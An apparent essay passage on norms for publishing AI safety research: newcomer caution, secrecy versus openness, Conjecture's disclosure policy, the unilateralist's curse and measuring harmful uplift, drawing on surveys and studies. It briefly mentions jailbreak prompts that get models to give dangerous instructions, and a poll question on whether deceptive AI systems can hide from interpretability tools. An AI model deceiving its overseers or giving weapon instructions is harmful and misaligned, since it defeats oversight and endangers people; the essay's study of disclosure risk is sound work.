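Nanda relied on his own experience of newcomers and gave no figures. The author's note adds a single case, of someone who progressed more slowly but did not leave the field. The note also partly supports the original post. If beginners can't judge how dangerous research is, they may see danger everywhere, as the author did, but they may also miss real danger. Nanda's argument therefore depends less on beginners' judgement than on how rarely a first project matters to anybody.

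### How a norm might turn people away

One of several problems in this exchange is that nobody can really supply the numbers the adapted estimate needs, so it's unclear what a few minutes' work would settle. The decision may then depend on a newcomer's temperament rather than the paper's contents, so that an anxious newcomer withholds a paper that a confident one would publish. The norm is meant to make the field more careful, but it could drive away people who are already careful.

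Fear of blame is a separate problem because it depends on what newcomers think others believe. A newcomer who is fairly sure that a paper is harmless might still withhold it for fear that senior researchers will consider them reckless. Such fears may be exaggerated. One commenter on LessWrong wrote that junior people wildly overestimate how readily senior people form lasting bad opinions of them, and that the commenter almost never formed a confident bad impression of anyone's competence from a single meeting.

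Asking permission is hard even for newcomers who expect a kind answer, because they have to find an expert, interrupt them and show them unfinished work. People with a supervisor or well-connected friends can do this easily, but someone working alone in a city with no other alignment researchers may know nobody to ask. A rule that everyone should consult an expert is therefore hardest for outsiders to follow.

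The loss of practice affects newcomers who stay. Nanda described being repeatedly wrong as what improvement feels like, and people usually need someone else to tell them they are wrong. This is a bigger problem in alignment, given Chan's point about experiments, because a researcher with a mistaken theory may have no test that would expose it. Newcomers also lose practice when other people withhold their work. In their discussion of publishing interpretability research, Hobbhahn and Chan pointed out that people trying to enter the field may not have access to documents shared only privately.

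These problems need different remedies. Senior researchers could reduce the fear of blame by saying publicly that they don't expect beginners to trace every indirect effect. An organisation could make asking easier by appointing someone to read drafts. If 100 newcomers each sent in two drafts a year and each draft took half an hour, the reader would need 100 hours a year, which isn't much for a whole field. But the reader couldn't help with questions that nobody can answer. Newcomers who avoid every project that might advance capabilities also lose practice that nobody else can supply.

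### Permanence and size

The author's best argument is that nobody can take a publication back. Another commenter replied that this matters little, since almost any comment on the internet has irreversible consequences too. To justify caution, the author would have to show that the expected harm was large as well as permanent.

A simple formula helps to show how much being new to the field excuses. Let *p* be the chance that a paper matters to anyone other than its author. If it matters, it does good *b* and harm *h*. Either way, the author gains *f* from the practice and criticism that come with publishing. Measuring *b*, *h* and *f* in days of safety progress, publishing is worth *p*(*b* − *h*) + *f*.

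A low *p* reduces the expected benefit and harm in the same proportion, so it can't turn a harmful paper into a beneficial one. This is the sound part of the author's complaint about people who think their idea is important until they have to decide whether to publish it. But a low *p* doesn't reduce *f*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *b* is 2, *h* is 5 and *f* is 0.1. If *p* is 1%, publishing is worth −0.03 + 0.1 = 0.07, so the newcomer should publish even though the paper would do net harm if anyone used it. If *p* is 10%, publishing is worth −0.3 + 0.1 = −0.2, so they shouldn't. It is also consistent to work hard on an idea that has a 1% chance of mattering.

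The author accepted the commenter's reply about capabilities, but not about s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an enormous scale. They seriously worried that partial alignment could make such outcomes more likely. They also asked how someone could think their research good enough to post if it is harmless only because nobody will implement it. In the formula, an s-risk means a very large *h*. If *h* is 1,000, publishing is worth about −10 even when *p* is 1%, and the newcomer's practice makes no difference.

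So the size of the harm can be a reason for caution as well as for publication. But the author gave little reason to think that *h* was this large for any particular paper. The post says that this danger is even less clear than the other two, because a researcher would have to rule out outcomes they can hardly imagine. A senior colleague can't rule them out either, so if the mere possibility of enormous harm were enough to stop a beginner, it would also stop everyone else who works on the same techniques.

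Publication can't be undone, but a researcher who waits a month can still publish. That is a good reason to wait for a reply from a colleague who knows the subject, though not to spend the month worrying alone.

### Who should carry the duty

One commenter agreed with Nanda despite being quite concerned that the alignment field had done major harm by accelerating capabilities. The commenter thought a newcomer's first research was very unlikely to make a huge difference. Apart from people trying to advance capabilities, the commenter worried most about researchers who had been in the field for quite a while and had made progress on the broader problems of building human-level AI.

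The formula supports expecting more caution from experienced researchers. As people gain experience, their work becomes more likely to matter, so *p* rises, while one more round of practice is worth less to them. Kuhlau's criteria for life scientists also support this, because they limit a scientist's duty to harms she can foresee and prevent, and an experienced researcher is better at both. She is also more likely to know people she can consult in private, which makes caution easier for her.

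Experienced researchers may not be the most impartial judges, because their reputations, and sometimes their companies, depend on their results. Hendrycks's warning that researchers tend to believe what suits them probably applies more strongly to someone who has spent ten years on a method than to a newcomer. Giving senior researchers more of the duty is therefore a reason to have someone else check their decisions.

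Beginners also need to take more care when the harm would be direct. Nanda's argument is about indirect effects, and it works because a beginner's theory is probably wrong and few people will build on it. But an attack on a deployed model doesn't have to be profound to work. If a student finds a prompt that makes a model give dangerous instructions, the student and anyone who reads about it can see that it works, so *p* is high however new the student is. Newcomers could therefore ask whether they can describe how someone would use their result to hurt people. If they can, they should consult somebody before publishing. If they can't after an honest attempt, they can reasonably leave the remote effects to others.

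A newcomer's supervisor should be the one to raise the subject of dual-use risk. This removes most of the awkwardness of asking, and the supervisor is more likely than the newcomer to recognise a result that could improve models in general. Newcomers who work alone don't have this help, and they are also the most likely to learn the field's norms from forum posts.

### What alignment researchers believed in 2024

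Newcomers who fear blame need to know how many researchers accept the strict norm. The best available evidence is a survey by AE Studio, a for-profit company that also does alignment research. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports the answers of about 125 alignment researchers. The company recruited nearly all of them through a LessWrong post, *Survey for alignment researchers*, and gave $40 to an AI safety organisation for each eligible researcher who completed the survey.

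One item read: "Alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done." This is close to the strict norm, applied to capabilities. Respondents rated their own agreement on a five-point scale, then rated how much they thought the alignment community as a whole agreed. According to AE Studio's later post *The case for a negative alignment tax*, about 70% somewhat or strongly disagreed with the item, and about 65% disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. On both items, respondents considerably overestimated the community's hostility to capabilities.

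If that is right, a newcomer who withholds a paper for fear of disapproval may be following a norm that most colleagues reject. People can easily come to expect disapproval if those who favour strictness write about it more often than those who don't. But respondents in the survey weren't asked how they had formed their impression of colleagues' views or whether it had ever stopped them from publishing.

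The item's wording also limits what the answers show. "Some probability" includes a very small one, so someone who wants researchers to withhold anything likely to improve models could still disagree with the item. The item is also about doing research, not publishing it. Berg and colleagues suggested that respondents thought capabilities were advancing too fast for alignment research to make much difference, but respondents could equally have thought the benefits worth the risk. More than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, so they weren't indifferent to its speed. Two respondents found the items on capabilities unclear, according to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a longer version of the write-up that also covers a survey of people in the effective altruism movement.

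A reader of the longer version doubted that the sample was representative. They had abandoned the survey because they found it long, poorly worded in places and full of compulsory questions that didn't interest them. They also thought a little-known company would put people off, and expected the respondents to be more junior and less involved in the field than the phrase "alignment researcher" suggests. AE Studio replied that respondents came from organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, that about 80% had funding for their work, and that about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. The list of organisations is weak evidence, because a single respondent was enough to put an organisation on it.

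Both descriptions may be accurate. Most respondents were under 30, and only about 40% had been involved in the field for two years or more, yet 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. Experience seems to have affected some answers. One respondent found in the data that about 55% of those who had published a paper supported a pause, compared with about 75% of those who had not. AE Studio said that its main results held up when it filtered the sample in different ways.

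If the 125 respondents had been chosen at random, the margin of error on 70% would be about eight percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the majority. Selection bias could explain it, but the bias would have to be fairly strong. In a field of 500 people, for example, fewer than about 43% of the 375 who didn't answer would have to reject the item to bring the overall share below half.

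The finding that respondents misjudged their colleagues is less certain. They were predicting the views of the whole community, but AE Studio compared their predictions with the views of only those who answered. If stricter researchers were less likely to respond, the predictions could have been more accurate than they looked. In a similar dispute about the second survey, a commenter who had worked on a much larger survey of effective altruists said that AE Studio had understated how strongly the most engaged members prioritise risks from AI. The company replied that the two surveys had asked different groups different questions.

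AE Studio also has an interest in the result, because it wants to find alignment methods that make AI systems more capable. An alignment tax is what developers give up to make a system safe, so AE Studio calls this a negative alignment tax. Its *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that companies will adopt such methods for their own benefit, so taboos against advancing capabilities may backfire. It gives RLHF as an early example of such a method. One reader objected that alignment work can make AI more useful on average while a safe system remains harder to build than a dangerous one, and AE Studio agreed that this was possible. AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* makes a similar case to policymakers and investors.

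AE Studio's interest is a reason to be careful with its explanation of the results, but it doesn't show that the percentages are wrong. Anyone can check them against the anonymised answers, which the company released with its *alignment survey dashboard*. The survey's age is a bigger limitation. At the time, most respondents did not expect human-level AI within five years, and those who have since changed their minds about that may also have changed their minds about side effects.

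CaML, a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, later polled researchers and the public about alignment, but its published results don't cover whether researchers should avoid safety work that advances capabilities. It put 14 statements to a panel of 14 researchers, then collected 1,444 votes on 15 statements from a wider public. The results cover subjects such as animal suffering and whether deceptive AI systems can hide from interpretability tools. Most of the panel were particularly concerned with s-risks, so their answers to a question about avoiding such work might not have represented the field.

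### Junior people in biosecurity

If a cautious norm took hold in AI safety research, newcomers might face problems similar to those in biosecurity. A forum post about effective altruists who work on preventing engineered pandemics describes a culture in which junior people defer to senior ones without fully understanding their reasons. Even senior professionals disagree about what is too dangerous to discuss, so newcomers can't easily learn where the limits are. Senior people also find it hard to explain why an idea is dangerous, because the explanation might spread the idea.

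One researcher quoted in the post said that some junior people concentrate on a few approved interventions and give little thought to others. People had asked this researcher too many times whether they were going to work on protective equipment or germ-killing ultraviolet light. If newcomers to AI safety reacted the same way, they would consider a narrower range of ideas, but a survey of how many people joined the field might not show this loss.

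The post's proposals would help with some of the problems Nanda described. A manual could give newcomers clearer guidance about what not to share, though it would probably be harder to write for AI safety, where the dangers are often less specific. A hotline would let newcomers ask a trusted person without having to know anyone important, and a private forum would let people discuss sensitive work and get feedback.

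The evidence from biosecurity is also only testimony, and the cautious norm may not explain all of the field's opacity. A grantmaker replied that other reasons include the time it takes to write things up and concerns about donors and public relations. The comparison with AI is also inexact because a recipe for a pathogen is a direct danger, so biologists may have good reason to accept drawbacks that wouldn't be worthwhile for most alignment research. The post contrasts biosecurity with the thriving online discussion of AI alignment, which suggests that strict norms hadn't silenced alignment researchers as a group, even if they had silenced some individuals.

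### The number nobody has measured

No study appears to have measured how many people the strict norm turns away from AI safety. AE Studio's survey can't be used to estimate this, because people who gave up before becoming alignment researchers wouldn't have answered it. The survey found that alignment researchers scored significantly higher than the general population on neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions. This fits Nanda's claim that newcomers worry too much, but a field concerned with catastrophe might attract anxious people whatever its norms were.

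The missing number matters because losing even a few newcomers could outweigh the benefit of caution. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in 1,000 newcomers' first papers would bring dangerous AI forward by ten days, and that a strict rule would stop half of these papers. With Christiano's value of 10 for *C*, the rule preserves an average of 0.05 days of safety progress per newcomer. If each newcomer who stayed would have advanced safety research by five days over a career, the rule does more harm than good once it turns away more than one newcomer in 100. If the dangerous papers would bring AI forward by 200 days, that threshold rises to one in five.

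To find out more, training programmes could ask applicants and former participants whether they had abandoned or withheld a project for fear of advancing capabilities, and whether this had affected their decision to stay in the field. A programme could also give half of its participants a named person to consult about risky results, then compare how much each group published and how many were still in the field two years later.

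## What secrecy does to judgement

Withholding research can also harm people who stay in the field, because nobody can correct work they haven't seen. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who had worked at Conjecture, argued this in a 2023 essay about how people in AI safety treat ideas they consider too dangerous to share. He entered the field largely convinced that such ideas should stay secret, but changed his mind after seeing secrecy in practice. He would still withhold a completely new technique that made training a hundred times faster, and set strict conditions for withholding anything else.

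### Ideas that nobody tests

Suppose a researcher thinks of a change that might make language models much more capable. If she describes it in public, someone may tell her that another team tried it years ago, or explain why it can't work. She won't hear any of this if she keeps the idea secret. She could test it herself, but a proper experiment takes a lot of tedious work, and Millidge says people in the field often look down on such tests as capabilities research. So she goes on believing the idea is dangerous.

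A researcher who keeps an idea secret is unlikely to check whether it is new. A thorough literature search is gruelling, and it seems pointless if she has already decided not to pursue the idea. Millidge recalls hearing many times about ideas that would supposedly advance capabilities a great deal. When he later learned the details, he found that the ideas had been public for several years, with mixed results. Even a careful search can mislead, because researchers rarely publish their failures. An idea that seems to be missing from the literature may be an obvious one that several doctoral students tried and abandoned.

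These mistakes can make a researcher more secretive over time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 50 ideas that seem dangerous would work. A researcher who tests ten of them has an 82% chance of finding that none works, and she will probably worry less about the eleventh. If she hides all ten without testing them, she may believe she has made ten dangerous discoveries. She will then think such discoveries are easy, and may want stricter rules for everyone.

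When a reader of the essay asked for real examples, another offered one from hearsay. People at Conjecture had supposedly thought of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and decided it was too dangerous to share. Other researchers published the technique soon afterwards. If the story is true, it only partly supports Millidge. The technique works well, so the people at Conjecture were right that it was powerful, but keeping it secret achieved very little.

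Claiming to have a dangerous idea can also improve someone's reputation without risk. The person seems clever enough to have found something powerful and responsible enough to hide it, and nobody else can show that the idea is ordinary. Millidge compares this to a market. Traders who think a share is overpriced can bet against it, which helps bring the price down, but nobody can bet against an idea they haven't seen. He therefore expects people to overvalue secret ideas.

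Secrecy is more harmful when the person with the secret is in charge. A manager can defend a decision by saying the reasons are too dangerous to share, and the staff can't tell whether those reasons are good or even exist. Millidge mostly describes people who act in good faith and still drift into groupthink, but he also warns that a cynical leader could use secrecy to stop employees from comparing notes about misconduct, or to threaten whistleblowers.

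The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz made a similar argument about military technology in 1989. According to *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness*, a forum post about his essay, he believed people in secret projects tend to settle technical disputes through politics because they can't easily bring in outside experts. He thought secrecy might work well in a short emergency, while people still have the habits they learned in open institutions, but he expected waste and corruption to grow the longer it lasted.

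A commenter on the post doubted that secret organisations inevitably get worse. Some have done technical work for decades without obvious decline, and the US National Security Agency probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking ciphers, years before it appeared in the open literature. The post's author also noted that private companies routinely develop products in secret. These examples suggest that secrecy may do a steady amount of harm, which its benefits sometimes outweigh.

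Millidge's essay is one observer's account. He doesn't count cases or name the people involved, and he could judge only the secret ideas that people eventually told him about. Those with really dangerous ideas may have been less willing to tell him. The incentives he describes are plausible and give good reason to think that researchers overrate secret ideas, but we can't tell from them by how much.

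### Tools that improve through use

How much a field loses through secrecy also depends on how it makes progress. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares argued for eventually closing interpretability research. A commenter, 1a3orn, replied that people underestimate the harm secrecy does because they think of interpretability as mostly theoretical. The field also produces software for examining and steering models, and such tools improve because people use them. The commenter cited PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks. Thousands of people have improved it by reporting bugs, adding options, correcting the documentation and rewriting parts of the code.

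Suppose each useful fix makes a tool 1% better and one user in ten contributes a fix. If 1,000 people use the tool, their 100 fixes make it about 2.7 times as good. If a private group of 30 uses it, their three fixes make it about 3% better. The private group's programmers would have to be extraordinarily good to make up the difference.

If the field needed only one great insight, a small group could keep its work private and lose much less. Some commenters on Millidge's essay thought that a few people produce the central ideas of a science, even if many others are needed to apply them. Their best example was Claude Shannon of Bell Labs, who, in one commenter's view, developed information theory when nobody else was close to its main results. Within a few years Richard Hamming, who shared an office with Shannon, invented an efficient code for correcting errors in messages. Another commenter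 replied that engineers would soon have found such codes anyway.

Even if the commenters are right about Shannon, nobody knows in advance who will have the equivalent idea for alignment. Millidge gives the example of Einstein, who was working in a Swiss patent office when he made some of his greatest discoveries. He couldn't have built on other physicists' theories if a few elite universities had shared them only with one another.

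The argument about tools suggests treating tools and insights differently. A team that keeps a new model design private loses outsiders' criticism. If it keeps a tool private, it also loses most of the work that would have made the tool good. But the argument doesn't justify publishing everything, since companies could use better interpretability tools to build more capable models, as 1a3orn accepted.

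### Sharing with trusted people

The best reply to Millidge is that researchers can withhold their results from the public and still show them to critics. Suppose each competent reader has a 20% chance of spotting a flaw in a paper. Ten readers together have an 89% chance of finding it. Another thousand readers could raise that by at most 11 percentage points, but any one of them might use the paper to build a more capable model. On these numbers, a small group provides most of the benefit of criticism with much less danger.

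Conjecture tried to do this with an internal policy, which it published so that others could hold it to account and improve on it. The policy covered information that might speed up the development of human-level AI, such as code or a theory that made training faster. It also covered the fact that the company was using, or was even interested in, a technique that other people had already published, since this might draw attention to the technique. Every project had one of three levels:

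- Secret projects had a written list of people who knew about them, and only those people could discuss them.
- Private projects were open to named groups, which could include other organisations.
- Public projects were open to everyone, though staff still had to use discretion.

The chief executive, Connor Leahy, was the appointed coordinator and had access to everything secret or private. Anyone could ask him to make a new project secret, and he had to agree unless he could give a good reason not to. New projects that might conceivably improve capabilities were to start as secret. A project could move from secret to private only if every member and the coordinator agreed. It could become public only if every member agreed and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approved. The company was still recruiting these outsiders when it published the policy, and was considering Christiano among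 others.

Conjecture kept the list of people who knew each secret short, because each additional person makes a leak more likely. If each person has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that 30 people will all do so is 74%. It falls to 21% if each person is 95% reliable, and to 4% at 90%. The company would fire anyone who leaked information intentionally, including senior managers, but it promised to be lenient about honest mistakes.

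Soares wanted his closed interpretability community to be a network across organisations, whose members would promise not to use one another's findings to advance capabilities. He didn't explain how to run it. A commenter suggested confidentiality agreements, central lists of trusted people and organisations, common security levels and perhaps a forum outside the public internet. The commenter admitted that this would make research less efficient, but couldn't think of a solution that would hinder it less. In another discussion, someone who favoured sharing results within small groups was asked how this could work between organisations, and whether anyone had tried it. They could only suggest keeping the work within a single research group.

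### Problems with trusted groups

Millidge considered this reply and thought the trusted insiders would soon get more requests than they could judge. Conjecture reduced the number of difficult decisions by accepting nearly every request for secrecy, but this made it much easier to hide a project than to release one. A single employee could start a secret project by asking, whereas releasing it required everyone's agreement and the time of busy outsiders. An overworked group would probably leave many harmless results secret because nobody got round to reviewing them. A network of several organisations would have more reviewers, but also more results to review and more disagreements about what was dangerous.

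Trusted groups also exclude people whose help they need. Millidge doubts that the field's current insiders will produce even half of the insights needed to align very capable AI. He points out that most of the people who have since advanced machine learning could never have entered the field if the experts of 2012 had kept their knowledge to themselves. A network could admit newcomers, but its members would tend to choose people they knew or agreed with. Newcomers might then learn to defer to senior members, as some junior people in biosecurity seem to have done.

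This weakens the calculation about ten readers, which depends on each reader having an independent chance of noticing the flaw. If all ten have the same training and the same blind spot, they may be no better than one. Conjecture also asked staff to avoid writing about secret and private projects where possible, which makes leaks less likely but makes mistakes in unwritten arguments harder to find.

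The group may also trust the wrong people. By Conjecture's formula, a network of 100 people who are each 99% reliable has only a 37% chance of keeping all its secrets. Some members might secretly use what they learned, and the others would find this hard to detect. The company relied mostly on the threat of a ruined reputation, which it thought was enough because alignment was a small field. As the field grows, people are less likely to know who has broken a promise.

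Conjecture's policy addresses part of Millidge's point about status. It stated that access to a secret didn't indicate rank, and that a junior engineer might know things a senior one didn't. It also aimed to let staff keep secrets without losing social standing. But a company can't decide what its employees admire, and Conjecture's coordinator knew everything, so access to secrets still went with seniority at the top. Millidge doesn't identify the organisations he has in mind, so his essay isn't evidence about how well this policy worked.

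A trusted group seems most useful for reviewing a few results whose danger someone can describe. The reviewers then have time to examine each one and can bring in a specialist when needed. If everything that might conceivably improve a model goes through the same process, all three problems get worse.

### The unilateralist's curse

Groups have another advantage over individuals, unrelated to secrecy. Suppose that ten researchers independently discover the same harmful result. Each has a 10% chance of misjudging it as safe, and will publish it if she does. The chance that all ten judge it correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one publishes. Even if all ten are careful and well-intentioned, the most optimistic one determines whether the result is published.

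*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) names this problem after the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to have overestimated the item's value. If *N* people can each take an action, and each has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one of them takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, assuming their errors are independent.

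They also worked out how much more cautious each person should be. In their model, a project is as likely to be good as bad, and each person's estimate of its value includes a random error. Someone deciding alone should go ahead whenever her estimate is above zero. If either of two people could go ahead alone, each should do so only if her estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations of the error. With four people, the threshold is 1 standard deviation. A researcher can follow this advice without talking to the others, but she has to guess how many there are.

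If the ten researchers can talk, they could pool their information, though this may be unwise when the information itself is dangerous. They could also vote and agree to follow the majority. With the same error rate, the chance that six or more of them misjudge the harmful result is about 0.015%, compared with a 65% chance that somebody publishes it when each decides alone. Researchers who can't arrange a vote can ask themselves how the others would probably vote. Bostrom and colleagues want people to keep forming their own opinions and to defer only in their actions.

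The curse matters less to a researcher who is the only person with a result, because she can't be the most optimistic of several people who have it. Her chance of a mistake is still 10%, so she may want a second opinion. But she may not know whether she is alone. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction. He told nobody at first, but assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. After war broke out he confided in colleagues because he feared a German bomb, and Bostrom et al. credit him with setting off the British atomic bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat.

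A trusted group can make the unilateralist's curse worse, because everyone who learns a secret becomes another person who could publish it. Before sharing a result, the group therefore needs to agree on who decides whether to publish it, not just promise to be careful.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepted the argument but thought that existing institutions often deal with the problem. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on despite signs of side effects, because many later tests exist to catch them. Armstrong thought the curse mattered most for small risks of extreme harm, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he put future AI in all three groups. His view supports group decisions about releasing a working method of attack, which somebody could use as soon as it was public. It gives less support to group review of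 a paper on how networks store facts, since a company would have to develop the idea and test a model before the idea could do much harm. But companies don't run those tests to protect the public from the paper, so the tests are a weaker safeguard than drug trials.

### When one objection is enough

The same reasoning can count against caution. Suppose ten reviewers independently examine a beneficial paper, any of them can block it, and each has a 10% chance of misjudging it as dangerous. There is a 65% chance that at least one of them blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues include this kind of case in their definition of the unilateralist's curse, and give the vetoes of the United Nations Security Council as a real example.

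Under Conjecture's rules for releasing research, a team of five and the coordinator all had to agree before a secret project could become private. If each of the six had an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting, they would block a harmless project 47% of the time. The real figure would probably be lower, because colleagues on the same project tend to make the same mistakes and can correct one another.

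With ten independent reviewers, a vote already makes releasing something harmful very unlikely, and a veto makes it almost impossible. If good and harmful papers are equally common, a veto is better than requiring six approvals only if a harmful paper does more than about 4,400 times as much harm as a good one does good. Some papers about biological weapons might exceed that ratio, but most interpretability papers surely don't. A group that worries about irreversible mistakes could require eight approvals out of ten, which would block about 7% of good papers. The strong majority that Conjecture wanted from its outside advisers is closer to this rule than to a veto.

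*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to any general rule of conformity. It argues that people already have many reasons to go along with the majority, including loyalty, fear of punishment and the difficulty of finding a better way, and that much of what we now call progress came from people who didn't. It recommends that people who want to stop an action argue from its specific harms. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their conformity principle might not have improved history, and that it would make matters worse wherever people are already too reluctant to act alone. One commenter replied that past experience is a poor guide now that a single invention might do irreversible damage.

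Alignment researchers may already be too cautious in some places. If a newcomer withholds a harmless paper for fear of what colleagues will think, telling her about the unilateralist's curse will make her more reluctant. The curse also applies to groups whose members are all trying to serve the common good. Employees who vote to keep an embarrassing safety result secret may be protecting their company's revenue, and a colleague who disagrees isn't necessarily the one who is mistaken.

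Voting corrects only errors that people make independently. If all ten researchers share a mistaken belief about a result, their vote is no more reliable than one person's opinion. Commenters on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* noted that agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from people who usually think differently, and that pressure to conform destroys this advantage. A group can preserve some of this advantage by asking members to write down their own estimates, with reasons, before they learn what others think.

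## Open research that weighs direct harms

Researchers can take a middle course between secrecy and openness without review. They publish by default but first look for harms that would follow directly from the result. Under this norm, a researcher tries to describe how someone could use her result to hurt people. If she can't after an honest attempt, she publishes. If she can, she estimates how much the result would add to what that person can already do, and compares the extra harm with the benefit of publishing. She withholds, delays or trims the paper only if the harm is large by comparison. She doesn't have to prove that no indirect harm could follow.

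This version of the weighing norm favours publication when the balance is unclear, so anyone who wants to withhold a result has to give a specific reason. It leaves out most indirect harms because researchers can rarely estimate them. Kuhlau's criteria for life scientists are similarly limited to harms that a scientist can reasonably foresee.

Some indirect harms are foreseeable, though, such as those from companies using a cheaper design. People who favour open research disagree about whether these harms should count.

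### When to withhold a result

Millidge would count it only in extreme cases. He thinks people should call an idea too dangerous to share only if they have strong empirical evidence and the idea meets four conditions:

- It advances capabilities substantially, by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.
- It works on real machine-learning systems at scale.
- The machine-learning community doesn't already know about it.
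- It has no implications for safety, so it would help only capabilities.

The first condition is easy to meet if Gao is right that most machine-learning papers contribute nothing. The second is much harder to meet, because few people outside large companies can afford to test an idea at scale, and anyone who did would be doing capabilities research. A researcher with a small budget could therefore almost never justify withholding anything.

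The fourth condition is too permissive if we read it literally. It would allow people to publish even the hundredfold training speed-up that Millidge would keep secret, as long as the method also made models slightly easier to interpret. He does say that none of his claims are absolute. A better test would be whether the safety benefit is large compared with the gain in capabilities. His conditions also don't cover misuse. A prompt that gets a model to help with a weapon doesn't advance capabilities, so it needs a separate test.

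Hobbhahn and Chan weigh how easily an interpretability finding advances alignment against how easily people could use it to advance capabilities. A finding might improve a model directly, or it might inspire someone else's design, as the work on induction heads did. It might also give developers a tool that speeds up their experiments, for example by showing whether a model has learned a particular concept during training.

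They also suggest that if companies are going to make models more efficient anyway, it may be better for the improvement to come from understanding models than from trial and error. They doubt that this advantage would last, because companies would probably keep modifying the new designs until they were hard to interpret again.

Researchers also have to decide how many people need to see their work. They can share it with a few colleagues, on an alignment forum, on a public preprint server or at a conference. Hobbhahn and Chan think most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a fairly small group of people working on similar problems, so a forum post may provide most of the benefit while reaching fewer capabilities researchers. But researchers can't fully control who sees their work. Nanda's work on grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to generalise long after memorising its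 training data, spread widely among academics after his thread about it went viral.

Nanda told Hobbhahn and Chan that doing no harm was an unrealistically high standard. He thought it was worth asking whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher, other than by improving their understanding of models. A researcher can usually answer that without forecasting what investors will do. He added that research is probably not worth doing in most cases if publishing it could do direct harm. Casper agreed that people should often avoid work that is too risky to publish, and said anyone who took it on should have no financial stake in the results. Their advice suits interpretability better than safety testing, because a company may need to know whether its model can help with a biological weapon even if it can never publish the details.

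In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) propose conditions for restricting what AI systems can do and who can use them. They think restrictions are justified when the potential harm is high, other measures aren't enough, and there is a targeted way to intervene. Otherwise, a restriction may prevent more good uses than bad ones. They describe limiting access to insights about algorithms as a blunt measure that may still sometimes be justified.

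Before withholding a paper, a researcher can also check whether someone could stop the misuse at a later step. For example, a person who uses an AI system to design a new toxin still has to make it, and governments already control many of the chemicals involved. The researcher has less reason to keep the paper private if such later controls are reliable, and more reason if an attacker could use the result immediately on an ordinary computer.

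### Publishing part of a result

A researcher who finds a serious direct harm can often remove most of it without withholding the whole paper. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, describes four levels of disclosure:

- Public release of the code, data and results, as far as the law allows.
- Public release with sensitive details removed, such as prompts or methods of attack, and a record of the reason.
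- Controlled access, in which vetted outsiders can examine sensitive material under agreed terms.
- Delayed release, in which the researchers announce now that they are holding something back, explain why, and release it once the risk has fallen.

Navaie compares AI safety research to the pharmaceutical industry. Drug companies publish their trial plans and data on side effects, but not instructions for making the drug. Similarly, a safety researcher could let others check the evidence for a claim without giving them everything they would need to misuse the research.

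Removing details from a paper does little good if a competent reader can work them out from the rest. Controlled access depends on people who have time to vet requests, which is a weakness of trusted groups generally. Delay helps only if somebody uses the time, for example to repair a flaw, and a delay with no date or condition for release amounts to keeping the work secret.

### What a result adds

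To estimate a direct harm, a researcher has to know what people could do without her result. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a way to measure this for AI models. They define harmful capability uplift as the increase in a person's ability to cause harm with a model, beyond what conventional tools already allow. Their measure is the ratio

U = performance of people with the model ÷ performance of people without it.

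Suppose 10% of people can complete a task with search engines and other ordinary tools, and 20% can when they also have the model. *U* is then 2. If nobody can complete the task without the model but some people can with it, *U* is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite *U* as a warning that the model has given people a new ability, and think it calls for the closest scrutiny.

Some researchers recommend testing people with ordinary tools, people with the model, and the model by itself. Testing the model by itself helps show whether people using it contributed to the result or only passed on its answer. Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they have to use harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, and they need evidence that success at the harmless tasks predicts success at the dangerous ones.

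A similar comparison can apply to a paper, with one group that has only what is already public and another that also has the paper. Researchers will rarely run this as an experiment, but they can estimate how much the paper would help the second group. A paper that repeats a well-known attack may look alarming but add almost nothing, while a routine-looking table of settings could be the one thing an attacker lacks.

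The ratio can be misleading by itself. If a paper raises an attacker's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%, *U* is 5. If it raises the chance from 50% to 60%, *U* is only 1.2, but the paper adds 25 times as many successful attacks for the same number of attempts. Deciding whether to publish therefore requires the actual probabilities, and a guess at how many people would try and how much damage each could do.

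### Novices in a biology laboratory

Most evidence about uplift in biology comes from written tasks such as drafting plans. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested people in a real laboratory. Of 153 participants with very little laboratory experience, 77 were randomly given access to language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. The models were the leading ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its known genetic sequence.

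The trial mainly measured how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of these rates, *U*, is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with language models greatly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it.

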